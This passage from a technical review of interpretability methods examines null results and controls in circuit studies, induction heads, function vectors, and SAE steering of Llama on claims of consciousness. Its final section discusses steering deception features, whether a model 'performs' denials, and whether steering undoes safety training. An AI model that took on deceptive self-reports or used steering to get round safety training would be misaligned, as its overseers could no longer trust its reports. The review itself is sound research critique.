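| Both names twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| "Mary" three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

The original circuit does better than the model it is supposed to explain, scoring more than twice as high on the last kind of prompt. Nainani and colleagues traced this to the ablation. The original circuit includes the paths from the second "John" to the detectors but leaves out the equivalent paths from other words, because those other paths had shown little effect on the original prompts. The detectors in the circuit therefore respond to the repeat of "John" but not to the repeat of "Mary", so the S-Inhibition heads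 suppress only "John" and the circuit gives the right answer. L8H6 attends about equally to the two repeated names in the full model, but more than twice as much to "John" as to "Mary" in the isolated circuit.

The original null result was correct, but only for prompts with one repeated name. Restoring the paths from the second "Mary", which the original experiments had good reason to leave out, greatly lowers the circuit's score, from 2.72 to 1.62.

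Nainani and colleagues conclude that the model reuses its circuit. All 26 heads reappear for both new kinds of prompt, and the number of connections rises only from 110 to 120 for one and 130 for the other. Part of this overlap comes from the method, since they started with the old circuit and looked for paths to add. But they also measured the direct effect of every head in the model and found no new Name Movers. The revised circuits are still incomplete, reproducing a little over three-quarters of the model's logit difference.

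In these prompts the same heads also have opposing effects on the answer. Information that reaches the S-Inhibition heads from the second "John" favours the right answer, while information from the second "Mary" opposes it. Replacing a detector's output at both positions could therefore produce two effects that partly cancel. Patching one position at a time avoids this cancellation.

### Heads that serve more than one task

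Reuse can extend to other tasks. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks* (2024), Merullo and colleagues compared the name circuit in GPT-2 medium with the circuit for Colored Objects, a task where the model has to state the colour of an object mentioned in the prompt. The two circuits share about 78% of their heads. Dutta and colleagues (2024) found something similar in the step-by-step reasoning of Llama-2 7B, where the heads they identified on one part kept over 90% of the accuracy on the other parts.

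Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) report both results in the literature review of *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, but they are cautious about them. The 78% comes from one search per task and counts heads. A head can send its output to many later components, so two tasks may use the same head through different connections. In their own experiments, Bayat Makou and colleagues first kept only the connections that their search had selected. Keeping every outgoing connection of the same components instead raised accuracy by 22 to 85 percentage points, depending on the model.

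Someone planning an intervention can use a list of shared heads to choose which heads to try. A shared head may still do nothing in the second task if that task doesn't use the connection that mattered in the first. A head that is nearly idle under ordinary conditions may also be able to contribute, as L10H2 shows.

### Verb agreement in different wordings

In the name task, the mode depended on which names the prompt repeated. The second case is about whether ordinary rewording alone can change which components produce a behaviour.

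In the subject-verb agreement task, a model should prefer singular verbs such as "is" after "The book on the table" and plural verbs such as "are" after "The books on the table". Vaidyanathan and colleagues report a correlation of 0.996 between the rankings of heads by removal and by insertion, which they attribute to the two prompts differing in only a single word. But the prompts in a pair otherwise have the same wording, so the interaction can't reveal a gate that depends on that wording.

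Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, compared wordings directly. They score each edge, meaning a connection that carries one component's output to another, by moving the input from the corrupted prompt to the clean one in K small steps:

score = Σ (slope of the output with respect to the activation at step k) × (change in the activation during step k)

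The sum runs over the K steps. An edge scores highly if its activation changes while the output is sensitive to it. EAP-IG, the method that Wu, Tonin and Cevher set out to improve, multiplies an average slope by the total change. That can mislead when most of an activation's change happens where the output is insensitive to it.

Researchers found a separate circuit in GPT-2 small for each of 1,000 verb-agreement prompts written from several templates. They chose a circuit size at which the circuits reproduced the model's behaviour to within 20% on average. They measured overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that occur in either. The templates fell into two groups. Circuits within a group overlapped substantially, while circuits from different groups shared almost no edges.

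Different templates also gave different circuits for the name task and the year task, both in GPT-2 small and in Pythia-160M, a small model from the research group EleutherAI. For the name task, this seems to conflict with the full reuse of heads that Nainani and colleagues reported. However, the two studies used different prompts and counted different things, and only Wu, Tonin and Cevher built each circuit from scratch.

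They conclude that it may be impossible to find a complete circuit for a task, because nobody can test every template, and that interventions based on known templates may fail on new ones. Their most direct evidence for the second point is a single example, in which they patched a prompt with a circuit they had found on another prompt. The circuit was meant to favour plural verbs, but the model moved towards singular ones.

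The rest of the argument relies on overlap between circuits, but their own work shows that sharing more edges doesn't necessarily mean sharing more computation. They studied models whose training had forced most weights to zero, hoping that such models would merge the circuits for different templates. As the number of nonzero weights fell, circuits for different templates did overlap more, but so did circuits for different tasks.

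### Different circuits that do the same job

Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this by varying how common the words in a prompt were in the model's training data, while keeping the task and the rest of the wording the same. In their main task, the prompt contains five unrelated words, a sixth word, ten distractors and then the first five words again, and the model has to copy the sixth. They sorted words into four frequency bands and added a fifth condition that mixed the bands. In each condition, they searched automatically for circuits three times, with fresh words each time, on each of five Pythia models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. This gave them 75 circuits.

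The search, called ACDC, tests edges by removing them one at a time and keeps those whose removal changes the output by more than a set amount. Circuits from different bands consistently shared slightly fewer edges than circuits from the same band. In Pythia-1.4B, for example, the Jaccard index was 0.366 between bands and 0.385 within them. Someone who looked only at the edges could have concluded that the model treats rare and common words differently.

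To see whether the differences mattered, Bayat Makou and colleagues started with the edges shared by all five conditions, added those selected in only one, and measured how much accuracy improved in that condition and in the others. In Pythia-1.4B, accuracy rose by 75.6 percentage points in that condition and by 73.3 points in the others. The ratio of the second gain to the first, which they call transfer efficiency, was 0.97 for Pythia-1.4B and at least 0.81 for every model. In every model above 70 million parameters, the edges shared by at least three conditions recovered at least 99% of the full circuit's advantage over the edges shared by all five.

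The proposed explanation is redundancy. When several routes can each do the same job, the search has to keep one and discard the rest, and small differences between prompts can change which one it keeps. Repeated searches support this, since only about 1% of the edges specific to one condition appeared in all three searches for that condition.

They also took the residual stream at the last position from a prompt in one band and patched it into a prompt from another. In the four larger models, the output followed the patch at least 94% of the time. Patching in the first three layers never worked, even within a band. These success rates come from each model's best layer, which was the last layer in two of the four models and the third from last in the other two. The result is less informative about mechanism than it sounds, because the stream may already contain the answer by then, and a patch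 containing the answer should work however the model arrived at it.

A smaller experiment on verb agreement gave similar results. The prompts were six tokens long, with a noun of the opposite number between the subject and the verb, and the model had to choose between "is" and "are". Edges specific to one band had a transfer efficiency of 0.94 to 0.99 in the bands whose words could be matched for length. Circuits did better on their own band by at most 1.9 percentage points, and this advantage remained statistically significant only in Pythia-410M after correcting for testing five models.

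### A task with two known routes

A finding of "no functional difference" is a null result, so Bayat Makou and colleagues needed to show that their procedure could find a difference where one exists. They built a task in which the first token of the prompt sets the rule. Under one rule, the model must find an earlier occurrence of a word and copy what followed it. Under the other, it must ignore the rest of the prompt except the query word and answer from a table memorised in training. Two prompts that differ only in the first token can therefore have different right answers.

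They trained ten small transformers on it, and seven learned both rules. Before searching for circuits, they checked by direct ablation that the rules used separate parts of the network. Six models passed this test, which required that removing the attention heads in layers 1 to 3 impair copying but not the memorised answers, and that removing the MLPs in those layers impair the memorised answers but not copying.

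The search found the difference in all six cases. Circuits from repeated searches under one rule worked equally well on each other's prompts. Edges specific to one rule did not help with the other (transfer efficiency −0.06). Overlap between circuits fell from 0.79 within a rule to 0.21 between rules, compared with 0.14 expected by chance for circuits of those sizes.

This is a good positive control because a separate test provided the evidence for two routes. Its main weakness is that the two routes differed so much. One rule uses attention and the other uses MLPs, so they are much easier to tell apart than two overlapping routes in a model trained on ordinary text. Bayat Makou and colleagues say they have not shown that their method would detect such overlapping routes.

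A power analysis partly addresses this gap by estimating how small a difference the test could have detected. On the copying task, the test had an 80% chance of detecting an advantage of 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points on a circuit's own band, depending on the model. It could easily have missed smaller advantages. The band-specific edges did show a similar advantage, 1.6 to 2.9 points, which was statistically significant in all five models.

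Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this remainder to the ablation method, because it disappears when they set the discarded activations to zero instead of taking them from another prompt. That argument is weak for the three largest models, because zero ablation damages them so badly that adding the edges never raises accuracy by even half a percentage point. This floor effect would hide any advantage. Replacing the activations with averages instead gives an advantage of about 5 to 7 points in those models, which is larger than the remainder but not statistically significant. It is safer to conclude that any specialisation by word frequency is small compared with what the bands share.

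### Taking a patch to a new wording

The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Bayat Makou and colleagues changed the words and kept the sentence pattern, while Wu, Tonin and Cevher changed the pattern. Random variation in the search can explain the first result, since two searches in the same band differed almost as much as searches in different bands. It can't easily explain the second, because it would also have reduced the overlap within each group of templates, which was substantial.

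Almost no overlap between the circuits doesn't prove that the model uses different computations for the two groups of templates. The decisive experiment would be to run one group's circuits on the other group's prompts, with everything else ablated, and see whether the model still chooses the right verb. The one patch that backfired suggests that the model would fail at least sometimes, but one example isn't enough to estimate how often.

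A patch that works on one wording and does nothing on another has at least two explanations. If the wordings use separate circuits, the component is unimportant under the second wording, and the null result is not evidence against its role under the first. If the wordings share a mechanism with several interchangeable routes, the component may contribute under both, but another route may be able to compensate for it under the second. Ablating single edges won't distinguish these cases, but removing the known routes together might, as it did for the Backup Name Movers.

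The patch may also have been applied at the wrong token position. If rewording moves the subject from the second token to the fifth, a patch at the second token can miss a mechanism that hasn't changed. A patch is always applied at some position, whereas ACDC, as Bayat Makou and colleagues used it, keeps or discards an edge at every position at once. By that standard, most of the connections that Nainani and colleagues had to add for the second "Mary" might not count as new, since they lead from a different word into heads already in the circuit.

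Scores on the usual scale are divided by the full model's response to the change of subject, so it helps to check first how strong that response is under the new wording. Wu, Tonin and Cevher describe a prompt on which a circuit of 31 edges missed the model's behaviour by about 27%, while a larger circuit missed it by a factor of around 80. Those figures exaggerate how much worse the larger circuit was, because errors of this size usually arose where the full model's response was close to zero. On such a prompt, a patch that has barely moved the logits can look enormous or irrelevant, so the raw logit difference is the better number to report.

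## Induction heads with and without examples in the prompt

A language model can learn a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights, which is called in-context learning. After several lines such as "I don't like it. Answer: negative.", a model that reads "I like it. Answer:" will usually continue with "positive". Without the examples, nothing in the prompt indicates that the answer should be "positive" or "negative".

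Induction heads, which help to detect the repeated name in GPT-2's name task, also contribute to in-context learning. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it. It depends on a previous-token head in an earlier layer. When the model processes an example's label, such as "negative", the previous-token head attends one step back and records that the token before was ":". At the final ":", the induction head attends to the labels with that record and copies from them. Without examples there are no labels to copy, so removing the induction heads should do little.

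### Removing heads when the prompt has examples

Yang, Cho and colleagues tested this on Llama and Gemma models of 2 to 70 billion parameters in *Unifying Attention Heads and Task Vectors via Hidden State Geometry* (2025). They ranked every head by how much it attended to the previous token, and separately by how much it attended from the final ":" to the example labels. They then zeroed the top 10% on each ranking and, as a negative control, an equal number of heads chosen at random from the rest. The table gives accuracy with eight examples in the prompt, averaged over six classification datasets.

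| Model | Intact | No previous-token heads | No induction heads | Random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 75.1% | 10.6% | 0.7% | 48.2% |
| Llama2-13B | 74.8% | 23.2% | 1.2% | 73.5% |
| Llama2-70B | 80.6% | 33.1% | 2.5% | 79.1% |
| Llama3-8B | 76.2% | 31.5% | 0.0% | 47.9% |
| Llama3-70B | 81.1% | 26.9% | 0.9% | 77.9% |
| Gemma-2B | 66.2% | 16.2% | 1.2% | 36.5% |
| Gemma-7B | 79.1% | 25.6% | 5.7% | 40.8% |

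Removing induction heads lowers accuracy far below what guessing between the labels would give. An answer counts as correct only if the right label is the most probable token in the whole vocabulary, and without these heads the models presumably output something other than a label most of the time. Removing random heads lowers accuracy by 1 to 3 points in Llama2-13B and the two 70B models but by 27 to 38 points in the other four, so the comparison between removing induction heads and removing random heads is clearest in the first three.

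Yang and colleagues also measured the hidden state, meaning the residual stream at the last token of the query. The output layer has one fixed vector E for each token, and the model ranks "positive" above "negative" when

(E_positive − E_negative) · h > 0

where h is the final hidden state. The hidden states of good and bad reviews can differ clearly and still produce wrong answers, if they differ in a direction that this product doesn't pick up. The study therefore used two kinds of measure. Separability is the accuracy of a simple classifier that the researchers trained on half of the hidden states and tested on the other half. Alignment, which they measured in several ways, is how well the difference between the classes matches the difference between the label vectors. High accuracy requires both.

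When the prompt to Llama2-70B contained examples, removing previous-token heads greatly reduced separability. Removing induction heads left separability largely intact but reduced every measure of alignment. Removing random heads had a negligible effect on either.

### Removing heads when there are no examples

Yang and colleagues then ran Llama2-70B on the queries alone. Removing induction heads now changed separability and alignment about as little as removing random heads, while removing previous-token heads substantially reduced both. (They plot these effects as curves across the layers, so there is no single figure for their size.)

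Removing the previous-token heads serves as a positive control, which makes the null result for induction heads somewhat informative. The control matters most for alignment, which induction heads supported when the prompt contained examples. Alignment is already low without examples, so a floor effect could have hidden any further loss. But removing the previous-token heads lowered alignment further, so it was not yet at its floor.

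The control was likely to show a large effect, though, because previous-token heads are mostly in early layers and removing them disturbs every layer above. Induction heads appear only about a third of the way up, and the test might have missed a smaller effect from removing them. A null result was also likely because Yang and colleagues chose these induction heads for attending to example labels, and a prompt without examples has none. The result still shows that these heads have no other function that these measures can detect.

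Accuracy can't confirm any of this, because without examples the intact model gave the right label only 0.24% of the time. Accuracy was 0.05% with the induction heads removed, 0.08% with the random heads removed and 0.00% with the previous-token heads removed. Even the positive control could lower accuracy by no more than a quarter of a percentage point, so the null result for induction heads is uninformative on this measure. Comparing the logits of the label words with each other, instead of requiring one of them to have the highest logit of any token, might have avoided this floor effect.

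### Examples with no answer to copy

Yang and colleagues also tested prompts whose examples did not include the right label, such as "Taylor Swift is a:" after four examples of people with other professions. In Llama2-70B, removing induction heads lowered accuracy from 57.8% to 37.8%, a much smaller drop than in the main experiment, while removing previous-token heads lowered it to 1.1%. They conclude that induction heads need the right label in the prompt to work effectively.

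The other models fit that conclusion less well. Removing induction heads cut Llama2-13B's accuracy from 52.2% to zero, although removing random heads had lowered its accuracy on the main datasets by only about a point. The induction heads must have contributed something besides the answer, perhaps the information that the answer should be a profession. "Nothing to copy" is therefore a better description of a prompt with no examples than of one whose examples lack the answer.

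Even when the examples contain suitable labels, a model's induction heads may not copy them. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, studied prompts that label sentences with invented words such as "foo" and "bar". In Qwen3-4B, about ninety upper-layer heads act as induction heads that match on meaning: they attend to examples whose sentence belongs to the same class as the query, and copy the labels. They do this mainly when some label in the prompt has occurred at least twice. Otherwise they attend to the first token of the prompt, where there is nothing useful to copy.

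Attention weights must add up to 1, so attention that goes to the first token is unavailable to the labels. Gao and Gao write the share that reaches the matching labels as

m = n·e^L ÷ (n·e^L + (N − n) + r + e^S)

Here N is the number of labels in the prompt, n the number that match the query, L the attention score of a matching label and S the score of the first token. Labels that don't match have a score of 0, and r covers all other tokens. Suppose two of four labels match, L is 2, S is 5 and r is negligible. The matching labels then get about 9% of the attention. If S falls to 1.35 and nothing else changes, they get about 72%.

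A direction in the residual stream at the last token controls S, and Gao and Gao added this direction to prompts in which no label repeated, after removing the heads that detect repeated labels. One reading head's attention to the first token fell from 0.91 to 0.37. The model's preference for the right label rose by 0.58 nats over the intact model (1 nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7), and removing the detectors accounted for 0.15 nats of that rise. When they kept the direction out of the reading heads' queries, the rise was only 0.43 nats. Keeping out a random direction made no difference.

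In these prompts the labels are available, but a gate diverts the heads' attention from them. In the experiment without examples, however, opening a gate would not help.

Experiments with small transformers trained from scratch suggest why the gate exists. It formed in all four networks that learned a version of the task where labels that never repeated did not help predict the answer. It did not form when copying was always the right policy.

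### Supplying what the idle heads would have written

If induction heads are inactive only because they have no input, inserting their usual output should restore the behaviour. Researchers do this by taking an activation, or an average of activations, from prompts with examples and inserting it into a prompt without examples. The inserted activation is called a task vector, or usually a function vector if it is built from the outputs of attention heads.

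Yang and colleagues averaged each induction head's output at the last token over 50 prompts with examples, added the averages, and inserted the sum at layer 30 of Llama2-70B. Accuracy on prompts without examples rose substantially. This is a closer control for the earlier null result than the previous-token heads, because it shows that the later layers still respond to induction heads' output.

In *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, Wessel (2026) tested which heads such a vector needs. Each example in her prompts has three arbitrary words. Under the ABA rule the third word repeats the first, and under the ABB rule it repeats the second. The model has to supply the third word of the last line. In Gemma 2-2B, symbolic induction heads determine which position to repeat, and retrieval heads then fetch the word from that position.

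A prompt with no examples gives only two words, so the model has no rule to follow, and it chose the first word 1% of the time. When Wessel patched in the outputs of 7 symbolic induction heads and 9 retrieval heads from a prompt with ten ABA examples, that rose to 56%. When the same heads were patched from a prompt with ABB examples, the model chose the second word 73% of the time. Patching only the retrieval heads from the ABA prompt made the model choose the first word 18% of the time, so the full patch did more than insert a finished answer.

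She then replaced the patch with a function vector, added at layer 12, and zeroed one group of heads at a time:

| Prompt without examples | ABA answers | ABB answers |
|---|---|---|
| No vector | 1% | 11% |
| Function vector | 86% | 89% |
| Function vector, no symbolic induction heads | 65% | 89% |
| Function vector, no retrieval heads | 13% | 29% |

In the ABB column, removing the symbolic induction heads doesn't change accuracy. This null result is unusually clear because accuracy is high enough to fall a long way, and removing the retrieval heads does lower it. The vector has made the symbolic induction heads unnecessary under ABB, but it only partly replaces them under ABA.

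### Vectors much larger than the natural signal

A function vector can work without recreating the activation that examples produce. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) compared the two directly in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, using a Qwen model to put verbs into the past tense and a Llama model to translate English into Spanish. Their baseline prompts kept the examples but shuffled the answers, so that "dog" might be paired with "gato". The results concern prompts with misleading examples, which may differ from prompts with none.

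They scored each intervention by how far it moved the model towards the right answer. A score of 1 means it moved the model as far as replacing the last token's activations, at the chosen layer and every later layer, with those from the unshuffled prompt.

| Change at one layer | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Activation from the unshuffled prompt | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Function vector, scaled to the natural change | 0.007 | 0.017 |
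| Function vector at its effective strength | 0.544 | 0.824 |

The effective vectors were 77 times as long as the median natural change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. At the same layer and token, a researcher would have found no effect using only the natural activation but a strong effect using only the large vector.

Patching every later layer is a poor control for patching one layer, because it also replaces the final activation and so must give the unshuffled prompt's answer. The large vector is a better control because it acts at the same place as the failed patch. The patch may have failed because the chosen layers, 7 and 8, are too early, since later heads still attend to the shuffled examples. Shih and colleagues leave open the possibility that the model represents the task elsewhere or only in later layers.

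They also compared each function vector with other vectors of the same length. In Llama, none of the others scored above 0.085. In Qwen, three scored 0.61 to 0.67, higher than the function vector, and one of these came from a different task. A random vector scored 0.175, so using only a random control would have made the Qwen result look specific to the function vector.

Wessel also used strong vectors, multiplying each by 25, but her case for a normal route is better because the ABA and ABB vectors produce different answers and both depend on the retrieval heads. The patches are even better evidence because they inserted head outputs at their natural size.

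### Heads that oppose the right answer

Heads that are active in two tasks can have opposite effects in them. In *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, Wang (2026) searched three Pythia models for heads that respond to the labels in the examples, using two families of number rules as tasks. Some of these heads, which Wang calls writers, support the right answer, while others, called cancellers, oppose it. Zeroing the cancellers raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points in all six combinations of model and task, though accuracy on these two-choice tasks was only 55% to 61% to begin with.

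In Pythia-410M, on one family of rules, zeroing the writers lowered the preference for the right label by 0.25 nats, and zeroing the cancellers raised it by 0.29. Zeroing both groups changed it by 0.00, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to +0.07. Someone who removed all these heads at once could conclude that they do nothing. Accuracy still rose from 54.6% to 57.6%, because individual answers can change even when the average preference does not.

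The roles were the same in the other family of rules, but not in every task. When Wang zeroed the cancellers from that experiment while the model gave antonyms, the logit of the right answer fell by 1.56, so they had been helping on this task. On country capitals, zeroing them raised the right answer's logit, as on the number rules. Wang measured only the right answer's logit in these two tasks, so the fall on antonyms could have been part of a fall in all the logits, though a general fall should have shown up on the capitals too.

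Induction heads also play different roles in different models. When Gao and Gao removed the 16 heads in Llama-3.2-3B that scored highest on a standard induction test, the model's preference for the right label rose by about one nat. These heads had been keeping the reading heads' attention on the first token, which helped keep the gate closed.

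## Steering reports of experience inside and outside a self-referential prompt

Induction heads have nothing to copy when the prompt contains no examples, which explains why intervening on them then has no effect. A null result is harder to explain when the mode depends on what the prompt tells the model to attend to. In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025) steered an open model while asking whether it was conscious. The steering usually determined the answer after a prompt that told the model to attend to its own focusing, but never did after three other prompts. They conclude that the effect is specific to the state that the self-referential prompt induces.

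This steering can't settle whether any language model has experiences. A "report" here is only text that claims an experience.

### Four prompts and two questions

The self-referential prompt announces a feedback loop, tells the model to "focus on any focus itself" and rules out "abstract, third-person explanations". It doesn't mention consciousness or experience. The three comparison prompts are:

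- a history prompt, which asks for an account of the Roman Empire that keeps building on what the model has already written
- a conceptual prompt, which asks for ideas about consciousness
- a zero-shot prompt, which has no opening instruction, so the model sees only the final question.

In a first experiment without steering, seven closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google responded to the opening prompt and then answered an open question about what, if anything, "the direct subjective experience" was at that moment. Another language model judged whether each answer reported an experience. After the self-referential prompt, Gemini 2.0 Flash reported an experience in 66% of trials, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 96% and the other five models in 100%. After each comparison prompt, six of the models did so in at most 2% of trials. Claude 4 Opus reported an experience in 82% of history trials, 22%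 of conceptual trials and 100% of zero-shot trials.

Berg and colleagues also tried four rewordings of the self-referential prompt, and rates of reported experience stayed high. But every version includes some ban on abstract or third-person explanation, which the comparison prompts lack. That ban might discourage the usual disclaimer ("As an AI language model...") even without any self-reference. A prompt with the same ban that told the model to keep its attention on a candle flame would help to separate the effect of the ban from that of self-reference.

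### Sparse autoencoder features

Steering requires access to a model's activations, so the second experiment used an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, and a sparse autoencoder (SAE) from the company Goodfire. An SAE is a small network that learns to rewrite an activation x as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + ... + fₙdₙ

Here b is a fixed offset, each d is a direction, and each f is the strength of that direction in this activation. "Sparse" means nearly all the strengths are 0 for any one activation. A direction together with its strength is called a feature, or a latent. A person or, more often, another language model labels each feature based on the texts where its strength is high.

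To steer with feature i, researchers add a multiple of its direction:

x′ = x + αdᵢ

A positive α amplifies the feature and a negative α suppresses it. A negative α can cancel an active feature, but unlike ablation, it also changes the activation when the feature's strength is already 0. In the usual kind of SAE, a feature's strength can't fall below 0, so this change is in a direction the feature never produces by itself. An effect of suppression therefore doesn't show that the feature was active beforehand.

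Berg and colleagues picked features whose labels mentioned deception or roleplay, such as "Tactical deception and misdirection methods". They gave the model the self-referential prompt, let it respond, and then asked, "Are you subjectively conscious in this moment?" They varied α from −0.6 to +0.6 on Goodfire's scale, with ten runs at each setting. For all six features they plot, suppression brought the rate of affirmative answers close to 100% and amplification sharply reduced it.

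For the main comparison, they drew two to four of these features at random in each trial and steered them together, with α between −0.6 and −0.4 or between +0.4 and +0.6. The table gives the share of trials with a report.

| Prompt | Features suppressed | Features amplified |
|---|---|---|
| Self-referential | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| History | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Conceptual | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Zero-shot | 0.00 | 0.00 |

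The self-referential row comes from 50 trials per setting, with 48 reports and 8 reports, and the other rows from 20 per setting. (The appendix gives 20 trials for every condition, but no whole number of reports out of 20 makes 0.96.)

### What the six zeros can show

Companies train chat models to deny being conscious, so suppressing these features might just weaken the effect of that training. Berg and colleagues answer that the same steering produced no claims of experience under the comparison prompts, which they take as a sign that the effect depends on self-reference.

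Only the suppression trials are informative about that answer. Amplification lowers the rate, and these rates were already zero, so the three zeros under amplification can't support it.

Zero reports in 20 trials puts the true rate below about 14%, with 95% confidence. If the three comparison prompts share a single rate, zero reports in 60 trials puts it below about 5%. Suppressing these features therefore doesn't make Llama claim to be conscious under every prompt, and the difference from 0.96 is far too large to be chance.

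Steering could have had the same effect inside the model under both prompts and still produced no reports under the history prompt. Under the self-referential prompt, the odds of a report rose from 8:42 with the features amplified to 48:2 with them suppressed, a 126-fold increase. Suppose the odds under the history prompt are 1:20,000 with the features amplified, and suppression multiplies them by the same 126. The rate would then be about 0.6%, and 20 trials would contain no reports 88% of the time. The self-referential prompt would only have raised the starting odds, and steering would have added the same amount to the logits under both prompts. But the counts of yes and no answers would make it look as if a report required both the self-referential prompt and suppression.

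Comparing the logits of "Yes" and "No" after the direct question would help distinguish these possibilities. If suppression raised the logit difference by a similar amount under all four prompts, its effect would not be specific to the self-referential state, even though it changed the answers only in that state.

### Could the comparison prompts have produced a report?

To count the zeros under suppression as evidence against a general effect, we should first show that strong enough steering can make Llama claim an experience under these prompts. The experiment provides only partial evidence that it can.

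Claude 4 Opus's responses show that a model can report experience after the comparison prompts and that the judge can recognise such reports. But it is a different model from the one that was steered, and it answered the open question. Berg and colleagues had worded that question to avoid the automatic denials that direct questions about consciousness often trigger, yet they used a direct question in the steering experiment. Without the self-referential prompt to counteract it, the direct question may have produced a denial almost regardless of the steering. Repeating the comparison trials with the open question would be an easy improvement.

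A better positive control would be to amplify a feature that represents first-person experience and ask the direct question after the history prompt. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), two of whom also worked on the Berg study, show in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* that amplifying a Goodfire feature in Llama 3.3 70B can shift the model's answers toward that feature's topic. They asked practical questions while amplifying an unrelated feature, and adjusted its strength until the model's first attempts at an answer averaged 30 out of 100 for relevance. In one run, they asked how to calculate probability while amplifying a feature for body positions, and the model wrote about standing, sitting and lying down.

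If amplifying an experience feature changed the answer after the history prompt to "yes", the zeros for the deception features would be much more informative. If the answer stayed "no", the zeros would show little, because with that prompt and question, no steering of this strength might be able to change the answer.

McKenzie and colleagues also found that the model sometimes broke off, returned to the original question and gave a better answer while the steering was still on. Such recoveries could in theory mask the effect of steering on the final answer. But they occurred in only 3.8% of responses, which is too rare to account for 60 denials out of 60.

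A more likely complication is the text the model writes before the question. If the steering is on from the start, it can change the model's response to the self-referential prompt, and that response stays in the context and influences the answer. After the history prompt, the model's earlier text is about Rome, and in the zero-shot condition there is none. The same features could therefore have less effect under the comparison prompts because the model had written nothing relevant.

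McKenzie and colleagues tested their own effect this way by giving an unsteered model the beginning of an off-topic answer. It corrected itself in 7% to 13.5% of trials, compared with 2% to 3% for the steered model, so the text alone was enough to trigger a correction. For the consciousness question, researchers could run a similar test by steering the model only while it writes its first response and, in a separate run, only while it answers the question.

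### Truthfulness and discouraged topics

Berg and colleagues applied the same steering to TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. The model answered truthfully 44% of the time with the features suppressed and 20% with them amplified. Suppression gave the higher score in 28 of the 29 categories that allowed a comparison. Berg and colleagues suggest that the features may govern honesty in general, and that the model may therefore be performing when it denies having experience rather than when it claims to have it.

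TruthfulQA has nothing to do with self-reference, and the steering clearly changes Llama's answers to it, so the zeros can't mean that the steering works only under the self-referential prompt. TruthfulQA is therefore a positive control for the intervention, but not for the measure, because it doesn't show that Llama could have claimed experience outside that prompt.

The comparison is weaker evidence about honesty than it looks, because both models are steered. If the unsteered model is truthful more than 44% of the time, suppression also makes it less truthful, just not by as much as amplification does. Greater accuracy about misconceptions also doesn't establish that "yes" is the honest answer to the question about consciousness. Suppression might favour "yes" to any direct question after the self-referential prompt. Asking "Are you a human being?" in the same setup would check for that.

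The study's other test covered topics that safety training discourages. If suppression weakened this training in general, it should also have made the model more willing to write harmful text. A language model rated 20 responses per topic and setting on a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5.

| Topic | Features suppressed | Features amplified |
|---|---|---|
| Violence | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Toxic language | 1.00 | 2.05 |
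| Sexual content | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| Political bias | 1.35 | 1.90 |
| Self-harm | 1.00 | 1.10 |

Berg and colleagues describe the scores as at or near the floor under both settings, but this is not true of toxic language or political bias under amplification. Those two scores count against the idea of weakened training, which predicts that suppression, not amplification, would raise them. The score of 2.05 also shows that steering can change the ratings for toxic language, so the 1.00 under suppression is evidence that suppression does not raise them. The null results for violence and sexual content lack this support because neither setting had any real effect on those ratings.

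The larger problem is that the study describes no self-referential prompt before these requests. Without that prompt, suppression produced neither claims of experience nor violent content, so the test can't show that the two differ when the prompt is present. Sending the harmful requests after the self-referential prompt would be a fairer comparison. Berg and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out that suppression partly undoes safety training.

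### The prompt's effect without steering

Kaiser and Enderby (2026), in *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Large Language Models*, tested a similar self-referential prompt but did not use steering. They asked 51 questions about sentience, each in three versions, one about the model itself, one about language models in general, and one about humans. They recorded the probability of "Yes" instead of counting answers. The table gives their averages for Llama 3.1 70B, which is closely related to the model that Berg and colleagues steered.

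| Subject of the question | Standard prompt | Self-referential prompt |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 0.22 | 0.45 |
| Language models in general | 0.18 | 0.34 |
| Humans | 0.96 | 0.62 |

The model's average for itself is well above 0 even without the self-referential prompt, so a steering experiment with these questions could detect a change in either direction. But Kaiser and Enderby found that the increase came largely from a few questions, such as whether the model can attend to its own mental states. The probability of "Yes" to a blunt question about being conscious may still be close to 0, despite the average.

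Another possible explanation for the increase is that the prompt makes Llama less decisive about any question of this kind, since all three averages, including the one for humans, moved towards 0.5. The pattern is similar in Qwen3-32B, where the figure for humans fell to 0.68. In GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, the figure for humans barely changed and the figure for the model itself rose only from 0.09 to 0.16.

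Kaiser and Enderby also trained classifiers to detect from the activations whether the model represents "Yes" as the true answer, regardless of what it says. For questions about Llama itself, the output of their most reliable classifier hardly changed, from 0.20 to 0.22, which might mean that the prompt alters the model's words but not what it represents as true. But for the questions about humans, which again serve as a positive control, the classifier's output fell from 0.98 to 0.54. It could no longer detect an answer that it had detected almost perfectly before, so the lack of change for the model itself is hard to interpret.

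They recognise a tension with the steering result and suggest a way to reconcile the two. Suppressing the deception features may lead the model to represent itself as sentient, rather than stop it from lying about what it already represents. They propose running the classifiers on a steered model, which could distinguish the two explanations, provided the classifiers still gave the right answer about humans.

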